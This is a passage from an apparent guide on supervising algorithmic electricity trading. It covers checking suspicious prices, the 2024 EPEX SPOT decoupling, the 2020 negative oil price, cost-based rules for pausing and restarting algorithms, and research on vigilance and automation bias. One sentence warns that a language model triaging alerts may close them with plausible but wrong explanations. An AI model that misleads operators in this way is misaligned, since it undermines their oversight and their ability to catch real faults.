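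The delay in publishing outage notices also affects what an operator can conclude when there is no notice. Suppose a second feed has confirmed a price spike, which puts the probability of a real event at 71%, and an outage is the only plausible real cause. If delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 15 minutes, the share of notices still unpublished after t minutes is e^(−t/15). After five minutes, 72% of notices are still unpublished, so the lack of one reduces the probability of a real event only to 64%. That probability falls to 48% after 15 minutes and 11% after 45 minutes. Five minutes without a notice is therefore far too soon for an operator to conclude that the spike is a fault.

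Frequency has limits as evidence. The study used 90 events of more than 300 MW in Britain between August 2022 and June 2023, but an unstated share were false positives that no later publication confirmed. Twenty-two were faults on the transmission network, which are often brief. Buying straight after these faults lost a little money on average, which suggests that many had no lasting effect on the price. Losing the same power station would also move the frequency less on the continental grid, which is much larger than Britain's and has more stored energy. Bowcutt and colleagues work for the companies that sell the detection and trading software they tested.

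Those commercial interests matter more for their main claim, which is about profit. In their simulation, the strategy beat steady buying only if the software traded within about 30 seconds of the event. An operator who only wants to know whether a price is real can use the same signal several minutes later.

A steady frequency shows that the grid hasn't suddenly lost a large amount of supply, but it doesn't prove a data fault. Wind that fades over three hours can raise prices without causing a sharp drop in frequency. A change in market rules can do the same, and an operator will find it only by reading messages from exchanges and regulators. Grid operators' warnings also help if someone checks whether they still apply. For example, the British grid operator warned of tight supply for the morning of 9 November 2026 and later cancelled the notice.

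An operator can also easily find an outage that has nothing to do with the spike, because in a large market some power station is out of service almost every day. If an operator can find an outage for 95% of real spikes but also for 80% of faults, finding one raises the probability that the spike is real from 71% to only 75%. A stricter test would require an outage of more than 500 MW that began in the ten minutes before the spike. If 40% of real spikes and 1% of faults pass that test, an outage that meets it raises the probability from 71% to 99%.

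Completed trades are the last check. An odd price in the order book may be a single order that nobody has accepted, whereas many trades between different firms show that people or programs are committing money at that price. This confirms only that the price is real, since the firms may all be reacting to the same false rumour.

### 25 June 2024: one country, two prices

The events of 25 June 2024 were both a technical fault and a market event. Normally, Europe's power exchanges pool their customers' orders in a joint auction, the Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC), which also sets how much electricity flows across borders. As a result, Germany has one day-ahead price for each period, whichever exchange a firm uses.

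At 10:08 an upgrade disabled EPEX SPOT's auction system, and customers could no longer reach it. The incident report, SDAC (2024), says that the exchange deactivated the upgrade but that the system remained too slow for firms to connect properly. At 11:30 EPEX SPOT told the auction's coordinator that it was having trouble collecting orders. The exchanges moved the closing time from 12:00 to 12:20, which didn't help. At 13:05 EPEX SPOT ran out of time, and the joint auction went ahead without its orders.

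An earlier clue was the cancellation of an intraday auction due at 10:00 that morning, which EPEX SPOT's *The Market Coupling Steering Committee (MCSC) initiated an in-depth investigation* (2024) attributes to the same fault. The system became responsive again at 13:38, and customers had about an hour to enter orders for a separate auction, according to EPEX SPOT's *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024*. The next table shows what an operator at a trading firm could have worked out as the day went on.

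| Time | Event | What an operator could know |
|---|---|---|
| 10:08 | EPEX SPOT's system fails | The login doesn't work. The firm's own connection could be at fault, but the cancelled intraday auction points to the exchange |
| 12:20 | The postponed closing time passes | The problem has lasted two hours, so a short interruption is unlikely |
| 12:40 | The exchanges warn of a partial decoupling | The fault is not the firm's own, and Germany may get two prices |
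| 13:05 | The exchanges declare the decoupling | EPEX SPOT will set its own German price, without imports through the joint auction |
| 13:38 | The system responds again | Bidding is possible, but the decoupling still stands |
| 13:50 | The exchanges announce a further delay | The joint auction could fail as well |
| 14:09 | Final results of the joint auction | The German price on the other exchanges is known, but the one on EPEX SPOT isn't |
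| 15:06 | Results of EPEX SPOT's auction | The extreme price is real and binding |

By 13:05, two hours before the extreme price appeared, an operator who had read the messages could expect EPEX SPOT's German price to differ from the others. The direction of the difference was also fairly predictable, because Germany was a net importer of electricity that quarter, but its size was not. An operator who hadn't read the messages would have seen a dead connection in the morning and an absurd price in the afternoon, which would have looked very much like two data faults.

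The messages contained errors. The 12:40 warning left out Nord Pool's Nordic markets, and a corrected version followed about ten minutes later. JAO, the office that auctions cross-border capacity when the joint auction can't allocate it, received a message that named the wrong cables, and it didn't have complete information until 13:16. An official message is strong evidence that something has happened, but the first version may have the details wrong.

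German prices in EPEX SPOT's auction reached €2,325.83 per MWh, according to the German network regulator's review, *Electricity market in the second quarter of 2024* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2024). The joint auction had used all the available cross-border capacity, so buyers on EPEX SPOT depended on German sellers. French prices were low because sellers there couldn't export. *Day-ahead power price spreads soar as markets decouple on technical issue* (Molteni, 2024) gives the daily averages as €492.04 in Germany and €2.96 in France. On Nord Pool, the German average was €103.01.

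The German price was real, even though it did not reflect the country's power supply. A trader told Molteni that Germany was "not reflecting reality", but EPEX SPOT maintained that its prices followed the rules and matched the orders it had received, and that volumes were in line with previous days. A supplier that needed 60 MW throughout 26 June would have paid about €709,000 on EPEX SPOT and €148,000 on Nord Pool.

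The decoupling distorted the lower price too, because the other exchanges had all of Europe's available cross-border capacity for a smaller pool of orders. Neither price was what an ordinary auction would have set that day, but each was binding for the firms that had traded at it.

Comparing feeds on 25 June would have given the wrong answer. Because of the problems at EPEX SPOT, the German regulator's public data site, SMARD, showed prices from Nord Pool and a third exchange, EXAA. An operator who saw €2,325.83 on the EPEX SPOT feed and checked SMARD would have found ordinary prices there. Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, that disagreement leaves a 0.3% chance that the €2,325.83 price is real. But the illustration's 95% agreement rate assumes that both feeds report the same market, and these didn't. Before comparing two prices, an operator has to check that they come from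 the same exchange and the same auction.

Privately negotiated trades gave a better hint. Molteni reports that German power for the next day sold for less than €100 until about 13:00, then for between €102.50 and €375 in thin trading. The timing fits the declaration at 13:05. The higher prices showed that other traders took the decoupling seriously, but the range was too wide to indicate much about what the price should have been.

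Two days later the futures exchange EEX confirmed, after a review, that it would include the prices in the benchmarks that settle its power futures (EEX, 2024). If the monthly benchmark is a plain average of 30 daily prices, using €492 instead of €103 for one day raises it by about €13 per MWh. A firm whose software had discarded the price as an error would have undervalued its June futures by that amount.

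This was the sixth partial decoupling in more than 3,700 joint auctions since 2014, or about one every 20 months. Danielski (2024), EPEX SPOT's chief executive, acknowledged in *Our journey to rebuild trust, transparency and mutually agreed improvements has started* that members had found the communication too complex, and set up a task force with them. According to the news service MNI, the proposals that followed included clearer messages and keeping markets coupled for as long as possible.

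The warning can be much shorter. On 31 January 2025, altered information in a database prevented the Iberian exchange OMIE from producing its orders for an intraday auction. OMIE told the other exchanges at 15:08, and an automatic decoupling followed at 15:12, according to the incident report (SIDC, 2025). Only the Italian and Greek exchanges stayed in the joint auction. Even a trading firm that heard the news at the same time as the other exchanges would have had only four minutes to interpret it before the decoupling.

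### 20 April 2020: software that rejected a true price

The opposite mistake is to treat a real price as a data fault. On 20 April 2020, the main US oil future for delivery in May fell below zero at 2:08 p.m. in New York, for the first time since trading in these futures began in 1983. It reached −$40.32 a barrel and settled at −$37.63, according to the CFTC's *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a staff report from the US futures regulator.

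Some customers of Interactive Brokers, an electronic broker, held two smaller or related contracts that settle at the same price. When that price went negative, the firm's internal market data system rejected the negative prices as errors, according to CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), the order that closed the regulator's case. Customers couldn't see the true price on their screens or enter orders with a negative price limit, and once the price was below zero they couldn't enter orders to sell what they held.

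The firm's credit system also never received the negative prices, so it overstated the value of those customers' accounts. The firm's software normally sells a customer's positions automatically when the account no longer covers the risk, but the overstated values kept those sales from being triggered.

A separate flaw made the losses larger. The firm normally required a deposit of $8,462.50 for each contract of one type, but its software capped the deposit at the contract's current value. At $2 a barrel, a contract for 1,000 barrels was worth $2,000, so a customer had to deposit only that much. As the price fell, customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the usual deposit would have allowed.

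The four checks would have given mixed signals that afternoon. The feed was still updating, since the price fell from zero to −$39.55 in 20 minutes. Comparing that price with the next contract would have wrongly suggested a fault, because oil for June delivery was still worth about $20 and every other delivery month also settled above zero. Like the two German prices, the May and June contracts were different products, since a June contract doesn't oblige anyone to accept oil in May.

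The negative price had a plausible physical cause. Demand for oil had collapsed in the pandemic, and anyone still holding the main May contract after its last day would normally have to take delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma, where storage was nearly full. A trader with nowhere to put the oil might well pay someone else to take it. Others were also trading, with about 890 accounts active in the contract after 2:00 p.m. and 8,021 contracts changing hands. But the market was very thin. In the last two minutes before settlement, the order book changed 1,157 times, compared with 22,077 in the same two minutes of the previous trading day.

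Regulators still disagreed about the explanation seven months later. CFTC commissioner Dan Berkovitz called the staff report incomplete because it "fails to determine the cause" of the plunge (*Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, 2020). An operator can't treat a price as false just because nobody can fully explain it.

The most useful evidence was in the exchange's messages. Its owner, CME, had announced on 3 April that it was flagging oil contracts for possible negative prices. More notices followed on 8, 13 and 15 April, including an offer to let firms test their systems. On the day, before the price fell below zero, CME told members that the contract had no lower limit. An operator who had read these messages could not assume that a negative oil price had to be an error, even though nothing in them indicated that the price would reach −$37.63.

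Interactive Brokers knew about the notices and was testing changes to its software, but it hadn't yet switched its oil contracts over. In effect, the old setting treated the price as a data fault before any person saw it. A filter that passes a suspicious price on with a warning leaves that decision to an operator, who would lose the evidence that something is wrong if the filter deleted the price.

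The regulator found that Interactive Brokers had failed to supervise its systems diligently and fined it $1.75 million. The firm, which neither admitted nor denied the findings, had already paid 272 customers more than $82.57 million in compensation. It offered customers who were logged in while the price was negative the difference between settling at zero and at −$37.63 a barrel, or $37,630 for every 1,000 barrels. By 22 April, the day after the May contract expired, the firm had fixed enough of the problem for customers to see negative oil prices and trade at them.

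## When is it right to pause or override the algorithm?

An operator usually has to decide whether to step in before knowing if an alert reflects a data fault, a market event or nothing at all. The decision therefore depends on what each mistake would cost as well as on the evidence. Stopping a sound algorithm can cost more than letting a faulty one run for a few minutes, especially if the firm has sold electricity that it still needs to buy. The operator can also restrict an algorithm in several ways without stopping it.

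### From tighter limits to the kill switch

The table lists interventions from mildest to strongest. Resting orders are orders in the order book that no one has accepted yet. The physical schedule is the deliveries and purchases a firm has committed to for each quarter-hour.

| Intervention | Resting orders | Open positions | Physical schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | Stay, even if they exceed the new limit | Change more slowly | Changes with each trade |
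| Only orders that reduce the position | The operator has to cancel those that would increase it | Shrink | Moves towards balance |
| A simpler model | Stay until the software replaces them | Move towards the simpler model's target | Follows that target |
| Manual control of one product | A person cancels them or takes them over | A person closes the position in that product | A person is responsible for that product |
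| Pause | Usually stay, and can still trade | Stay open | Changes only if a resting order trades |
| Kill switch | Disappear | Stay open | Stays as it was |

Lowering the maximum order size doesn't affect resting orders, because software normally checks an order's size only when it submits or changes the order. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, recommends this timing. If the operator lowers the maximum from 40 MWh to 10 MWh, a 40 MWh order already in the book can still trade.

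Allowing only orders that reduce the position works if the software has the correct position. If the wind firm's forecast feed has frozen at 60 MW, the software calculates no shortfall and will reject the 15 MWh purchase the firm needs, because on its figures any purchase increases the position.

Manual control of one product suits a wind farm, since its output at 18:00 doesn't depend on what it sold for 17:00. A battery's sales for one hour affect what it can sell for others. If a trader sells 10 MWh for 18:00 by hand, the algorithm has to account for that before it sells anything for 20:00.

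When operators pause an algorithm, they can either delete its resting orders or keep them for later. The manual from Deutsche Börse (2026), whose group supplies EPEX SPOT's trading software, describes one button that deletes all of a user's orders and another that deactivates them so the user can reactivate them later. Both buttons affect only orders owned by the logged-in user, so if the algorithm trades under a separate login, the operator needs another way to reach its orders.

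Disconnecting the algorithm is a poor substitute for pausing it, because its orders can stay active. On the same trading screen, users choose in advance whether a lost connection deactivates their own orders, all orders on the account or none. Deactivation takes effect only after about 80 to 100 seconds. In June 2020 Nord Pool's *Release note archive* announced a similar option for trading programs, with deactivation within ten seconds. FIA recommends keeping such functions optional, because removing orders can add risk as well as reduce it.

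Trades the firm has already made still reach the physical schedule after a pause or a kill switch. The clearing house for EPEX SPOT reports them to the grid operator four times an hour until the local deadline. A pause can therefore leave a battery with only some of its planned trades. Suppose its algorithm has sold 10 MWh for 18:00 and was about to buy 10 MWh for 15:00 to charge the battery. A pause between the two trades obliges the firm to deliver electricity that the battery won't have.

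### The stopping rule

Let p be the chance that the algorithm is wrong, L the loss that a pause would avoid if it is, and C the cost of pausing an algorithm that is sound. Leaving it running has an expected cost of p × L, and pausing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Pausing is cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a faulty algorithm would lose €40,000 over the rest of the day, and pausing a sound one would cost €10,000 in missed profit. The threshold for pausing is 10,000 / 50,000, or 20%. An operator who thinks there is a 25% chance of a fault should pause the algorithm, even though it is probably sound, because pausing costs €7,500 on average and running it costs €10,000. The estimated probability doesn't have to be exact, since a small error near the threshold makes little difference to the expected loss.

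Now suppose the firm has 1,000 MW of wind farms and their forecast has just dropped by 250 MW for four hours. If the drop is real, the firm has to buy 1,000 MWh. If it paused the algorithm until the market closed, it would pay the imbalance price for that volume, €50 per MWh more than the intraday price. This adds €50,000 to C, the cost of pausing a sound algorithm, which brings C to €60,000 and raises the threshold to 60%. An operator who sees a 50% chance of a fault should therefore leave the algorithm running.

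This calculation assumes that any fault is in the forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the firm has nothing to buy, and a pause does no harm. But if the forecast is right and the algorithm is wrong about prices, the firm is still 1,000 MWh short. A pause would avoid the €40,000 loss but cause €50,000 of imbalance costs, so a pause alone is never worthwhile. The operator should pause the algorithm and buy the electricity by hand.

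Manual trading also makes a pause cheaper when p is uncertain. If traders can buy 80% of the shortfall at the intraday price, the imbalance cost falls to €10,000, C to €20,000 and the threshold to 33%. This depends on having people who can trade manually. *Manual vs Automated trading*, by the software company Open Energi, recommends that traders and algorithms each be able to run independently. Volue's *The Hidden Cost of Running a Manual Intraday Trading Desk* (2026) describes such a desk as "one overwhelmed trader away from a costly mistake". Both companies sell automation, but an operator should still include the risk of human error in C, particularly at night.

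L is an average, and rare large losses can dominate it. Suppose a faulty algorithm has a 90% chance of losing €10,000 and a 10% chance of losing €1 million. L is then €109,000, and if C is €10,000, the threshold is only 8%. A loss limit that reliably stops the algorithm at €100,000 reduces L to €19,000 and raises the threshold to 34%. Good automatic limits let operators leave an algorithm they doubt running more often. If a €1 million loss would bankrupt a firm, it should set its threshold lower than these averages suggest.

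An operator can't work all this out during an alert. In its guidance on algorithmic trading, the British bank regulator expects a bank's kill-switch procedure to list the factors to consider when stopping and restarting (PRA, 2018). A power trading desk could add a current estimate of C, which software can calculate from the open volume, the time left to trade and the expected gap between imbalance and intraday prices.

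### When a partial step is cheaper

A partial step is worth taking when it removes most of the danger but little of the benefit. In the example with a 20% threshold, suppose the operator cuts the algorithm's position limit by four-fifths. If large positions cause most of the possible damage but ordinary trades are small, the lower limit might prevent €32,000 of the €40,000 loss, and give up only €2,000 in profit if the algorithm is sound.

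At p = 20%, running and pausing both cost €8,000 on average. The lower limit costs 0.2 × 8,000 + 0.8 × 2,000 = €3,200. It is cheaper than running when p exceeds 2,000 / (2,000 + 32,000), or about 6%.

Pausing instead of only lowering the limit would avoid the remaining €8,000 of losses if there is a fault, but cost another €8,000 in missed profit if there isn't. It is therefore cheaper only when p, the chance of a fault, exceeds 50%. The lower limit is the best option for any p between 6% and 50%, so an operator can choose it without knowing whether the chance is 10% or 40%.

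Partial steps don't always cost less than both running and pausing the algorithm. If halving the limit halves both the possible loss from running and the profit missed by pausing, its expected cost is midway between the costs of those two options.

### What waiting is worth

Checking a second feed or phoning the exchange can change p a great deal in a few minutes. The check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. If p is 1% and the worst result would raise it to 10%, an operator with a 20% threshold for stepping in would leave the algorithm running whatever the check showed.

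Suppose instead that p is 15%, and that a ten-minute check detects nine in ten faults but also wrongly flags one in ten sound algorithms. If the check flags a fault, p rises to 61% and the operator would pause the algorithm. If it doesn't, p falls to 2% and the operator would let the algorithm run.

The next question is whether to pause the algorithm during the ten-minute check. A faulty algorithm left running would lose €3,000 of the €40,000 in that time. Pausing a sound one might cost €500 of the €10,000 in a quiet period, but €4,500 if trading for the next delivery period is about to close. The table gives the expected cost of each option, to the nearest €100.

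| Option (illustration) | Quiet period | Just before a market closes |
|---|---|---|
| Run all day without checking | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Pause all day without checking | €8,500 | €8,500 |
| Check while the algorithm runs | €1,800 | €1,500 |
| Check during a pause | €1,800 | €4,800 |

Checking is worth far more than deciding whether to run or pause the algorithm without a check. In the quiet period, it hardly matters whether the algorithm runs during the check, but just before the market closes, pausing it more than triples the cost.

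The operator's screen should therefore show closing times, including those for trades with other countries. For trades across EU borders, the limit is moving from 60 minutes before delivery to 30, a change that ACER approved. The first borders switched in January 2026, according to *European intraday market moves closer to real time with 30-minute gate closure* (2026), a notice from the Croatian grid operator HOPS. Others have exemptions, which ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's electricity grid operators, lists border by border. An operator with 40 minutes left before delivery may still be able to buy from one neighbouring country but not from another.

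### Two data faults and a market event

Suppose the wind forecast freezes three hours before delivery, and the software switches to a second supplier that is usually just as accurate. The operator is certain there is a data fault, but p is the chance that the algorithm is wrong when it uses the substitute. If p is 5%, the average cost is €2,000 for running, €2,300 for lowering the position limit and €9,500 for pausing. The operator should leave the algorithm running and find out why the first supplier's forecast froze.

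If both suppliers fail and no good substitute exists, p might be 70%. With C at €10,000, pausing is clearly right. It is still right for the large wind portfolio with C at €60,000, where running the algorithm costs €28,000 on average and pausing it costs €18,000. But the operator can do better by also estimating the shortfall from the turbines' actual output and buying 80% of it by hand. That reduces C to €20,000 and the average cost of pausing to €6,000. If the price feed has failed too, the operator has to cancel the resting orders as well.

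A market event outside the model's experience raises p, but it doesn't automatically change the threshold. If L and C both grow fivefold, to €200,000 and €50,000, the threshold is still 20%. The threshold changes if one grows faster than the other. For the wind portfolio, if the gap between imbalance and intraday prices rises from €50 to €500 while L grows fivefold, C becomes €510,000 and the threshold rises to 72%.

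This is one reason two firms can reasonably respond to the same crisis in different ways. Lally's desk, which stopped its algorithms after one bad day in March 2018, was trading for its own profit. By pausing, it missed opportunities but probably wasn't left with a wind farm's shortfall to cover. Lally says the desk would have missed the most volatile market in years if it had relied on algorithms alone, which suggests it would have missed large opportunities without people to trade by hand.

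Montel's *Human vs algorithm decision-making in power trading* (2026) recommends letting algorithms handle most decisions in stable markets and giving people a more active role when markets are under stress. Montel sells software to trading desks and offers no data for this advice. The advice is sensible for a desk whose traders have information that the model lacks, but a firm that has to buy 1,000 MWh before the market closes also needs enough people to make the trades.

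Allowing only orders that reduce the position is often the best response to such an event. The algorithm can still cover a genuine shortfall, but if it starts with no position, it can't do what the British algorithms did in 2018 and keep selling into a rising market. The operator also doesn't need a precise p, which may have to be estimated from only one or two comparable events.

### Should the operator stop first and investigate later?

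FIA advises firms to block orders while they investigate whenever market data deviate from what they expect. This is safe in futures markets, for which FIA wrote the guide, because a firm that waits ten minutes can usually trade the same contract afterwards. The operator can still stop the algorithm after the investigation, so blocking first saves only what the algorithm would have lost in the meantime, which is €3,000 with the figures for a ten-minute check. Blocking first is therefore right if p exceeds 500 / 3,500, or 14%, in the quiet period, and 4,500 / 7,500, or 60%, just before the market closes.

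Few raw alerts reach even the lower figure. In the example of a firm with 19 false alerts a day, only about 0.5% of alerts were real. Over ten days, stopping for ten minutes after each of the 192 false alerts would cost €96,000 in quiet periods alone, while stopping for the one real fault would save €3,000. A firm that wants a stop-first rule has to improve its alerts or reserve the rule for a few serious ones.

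The advice is much stronger for faults that do their damage before anyone can investigate. If a faulty algorithm could lose the whole €40,000 within ten minutes, for example by resubmitting the same order after each trade, the quiet-period threshold falls from 14% to 1.2%. For this fault, FIA describes a limit that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until an authorised person switches it back on.

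A narrow block also disrupts less trading than a full stop. FIA's advice on suspect data concerns the orders that the software generates from those data, so a bad price for one quarter-hour needn't stop trading in the day's other 95. FIA calls the kill switch a last resort for when other actions have failed or aren't feasible. The PRA also expects banks to assess the risk that they will fail to meet their obligations if a malfunction stops trading.

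### Switching the algorithm back on

The same rule applies to restarting, so the algorithm should trade again once p has fallen below the threshold. But restarting adds risks of its own. If a trader bought the missing 15 MWh by hand during the pause and the algorithm's records don't include that trade, it will buy another 15 MWh as soon as it restarts. FIA recommends comparing the firm's records with the exchange's near-real-time report of the firm's trades, which would reveal the missing trade. The operator also has to review any deactivated orders before reactivating them, since their prices date from before the pause.

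The PRA expects the written procedure to name the people who may restart trading. It also expects new algorithms to be tested by a competent team that didn't write the code. A power trading desk could divide the work similarly, with the trader checking positions and orders, the developer explaining the fault, and someone from risk management approving the limits. Gathering all of them at 3 a.m. would be slow. If a feed has simply recovered and nobody has changed the algorithm, it is reasonable to let the operator on call restart the algorithm alone.

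A repair that changes the system needs more testing. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance on trading in financial instruments, says that firms should consider retesting after they retrain a model, replace a data feed or change a risk threshold. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms should therefore test a simpler model or a second supplier before they need it, since there will be no time to do so during a fault.

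Replaying recent data through the repaired algorithm shows whether it would now make better decisions. The most useful data come from the hours when the trouble occurred. The British financial conduct regulator's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (FCA, 2025), which examined ten trading firms, found that some quickly added new periods of market stress to their simulations. But a replay can't show how other traders would have responded to the algorithm's orders, and a developer who adjusts the algorithm until it passes may have fitted it too closely to that one event.

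The algorithm can then run on live data without sending real orders, as Lally's did while people traded in 2018. Suppose p is 50% after the repair, and a model that is still wrong would make an obvious mistake in one hour out of five. After seven hours without such a mistake, the odds that the model is wrong fall from 1:1 to 0.8⁷:1, or about 0.21:1. That makes p 17%, just below the 20% threshold. The calculation assumes that those hours include the conditions in which the model fails. If it fails only when prices spike, seven calm hours at night provide almost no evidence that it is fixed.

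The next step is to restart the algorithm with small limits, because only real orders reveal how the market responds. The firms in the FCA's review introduced algorithms slowly and in phases, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Those firms were deploying algorithms in financial markets, but the same method applies to restarting one after a fault in power trading. If the algorithm restarts at a tenth of its normal position limit and losses shrink in proportion, a remaining fault would cost €4,000 instead of €40,000.

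There are few published accounts of how energy firms restart their algorithms after a pause. Lally doesn't say whether the desk changed its models before it resumed algorithmic trading or only waited for prices to calm down. If it only waited, the algorithms restarted with the same weakness, and the next cold spell would have exposed it again.

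## Why do people miss or dismiss alerts?

An operator must notice an alert and take it seriously before they can weigh the cost of a pause. People fail at both, and psychologists have studied why since the 1940s, mostly in laboratories and hospitals. Their experiments identify errors that can happen on a trading desk, but don't measure how often they happen there.

### Attention fades during long watches

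During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that its radar crews became less efficient over a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then devised a test in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and responded whenever it took a double step. Their attention declined after 30 minutes, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*. Some newer tasks produce the decline much sooner. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes one in which people watch a stream of images, most shown for 0.8 seconds, and respond to the few shown for 1.12 seconds. Detection rates start to fall within three minutes.

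In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), participants judged 900 items in 18 minutes, and only one group received regular feedback on its performance. Both groups got worse at telling targets from other items between the first and last tenth of the task. The average decline, divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, was 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it.

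People may detect fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from noise, or because they have become more reluctant to report doubtful ones. Signal detection theory uses two numbers to separate these explanations. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between signals and noise in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence a person demands before reporting a signal. If signals and noise follow bell curves of equal width,

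share of real signals reported = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of noise reported as a signal = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The values in the table are invented.

| Condition | d′ | c | Real signals reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Less able to tell signals from noise | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| More reluctant to report | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |

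A manager who counts only missed faults would see the same drop in detection, from 84% to 69%, whether people had become less sensitive to faults or more cautious about reporting them. The manager could tell the two apart by also counting false reports, which become more common when sensitivity falls and rarer when people grow more cautious.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of work, recounts how researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which explanation is right. Some early investigators thought that caution mattered most when events were slow, which would fit a feed that updates every 15 minutes. People may also stop attending to the display for a while. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still treated the cause as an open question in September 2026.

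The decline also depends on the task. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (2023), people had to hold back their usual response when a rare target appeared. Their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks when the task was demanding, but stayed around 65% when it was easy. An operator who watches 200 data series for a fault that occurs once in ten days has a very different task from either group, so these percentages don't apply to a trading desk.

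### Alerts that people learn to ignore

An alert's sound or flashing light can catch the attention of someone who is looking elsewhere, but it loses this effect if most alerts turn out not to matter. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) distinguishes false alarms, which signal an emergency that doesn't exist, from nuisance alarms, which annoy people because they go off without regard to context. An alert that a solar farm has stopped producing at sunset is a nuisance alarm, because it is correct but nobody needs it.

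Hospitals have the most experience with this problem. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020) cites studies in which 80% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff who respond slowly, silence alarms or disable them. In one study from the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. That figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many real emergencies staff missed.

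Ignoring alerts is understandable on a desk where only one in 193 is real. Suppose an operator needs five minutes to check each alert and costs the firm €100 an hour. Checking all 193 takes 16 hours and costs about €1,600. If the real fault would lose €40,000, the firm should want every alert checked, but the operator has to make 192 wasted checks for each useful one, usually while other work is waiting.

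Experiments with drivers give mixed results on whether people trust a warning system more when it raises fewer false alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants looked for hazards in moving road scenes while sounds warned them of danger. Once the warnings included false alarms, participants ignored them at both the high and the low level of reliability. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers obeyed less reliable warnings less often, while others found similar obedience at different false-alarm rates. One found an advantage in false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. A trading firm that halves its false alerts therefore can't assume that its operators will start responding to the rest.

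### Trusting the software too much

People can also accept what software tells them despite evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) takes its clearest experimental estimate of this bias from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

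| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was incorrect. The researchers made up the AI product and its errors, so the study measures how people respond to advice they think comes from AI, not how a real product performs.

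Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong feedback from an AI model reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less. The same paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. Specialists judging familiar images may find it easier to reject bad advice than people who can't check it independently.

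The risk on a trading desk is probably greatest when software sorts the alerts first. If a language model closes an alert with a fluent, plausible explanation, the operator has little reason to reopen it. An operator who trusted the unrestricted filters that Canale tested would have missed every real attack those filters dismissed.

### Out of practice

Automation takes away the routine work that prepares people for rare and difficult cases, but still leaves them to handle those cases. Suppose a desk of five traders handles every quarter-hour by hand, or about 35,000 a year. If software takes over all but one in a thousand, the 35 that remain are likely to be the hardest, and each trader handles only seven of them a year.

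For *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) interviewed 18 people with experience of Nordic control rooms, including nine who had worked as operating staff. Many feared that automation would turn staff into passive observers who lose their skills and come under stress when something fails. Interviewees from grid operation and nuclear power also expected people to be slower to notice problems when they weren't actively controlling the system. These are informed expectations, but the study didn't measure how fast skills decline.

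A later survey, *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026), reports answers from 15 control-room staff at grid operators, who keep the Nordic grids in balance. They saw automation as essential because a more volatile power system needs more active balancing, but they were concerned about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience of too many tools and outdated systems made them hesitant.

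Svensson gives more detail about what appears to be the same survey. Nine of the 15 respondents were optimistic about more automated tools, but nine were also dissatisfied with the tools they had. One complained that so many events had the same alarm priority that it was hard to know what to react to. Another asked whether staff would keep "the manual fallback procedures fresh" or forget how to work without automation.

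Fifteen answers are too few to show how common these views are. Even in a random sample, nine out of 15 would be compatible with a true share of about 36% to 80%. This sample wasn't random, because a contact at each company had to pass on the questionnaire, some contacts never replied, and nobody knows how many people received it. The survey also measured attitudes rather than missed alarms, and grid balancing is a different job from trading. The respondents' complaint about tools does have some support elsewhere. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed control-room work at the grid operator TenneT in the Netherlands and described scattered tools, large volumes of data and a growing mental load.

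### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two well-documented failures come from share trading, not energy. In the first, the American broker Knight Capital received 97 automatic emails about a fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the case.

In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market, but missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but it could still be activated by a setting that the new code used for another purpose. The function could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and never retested the rest.

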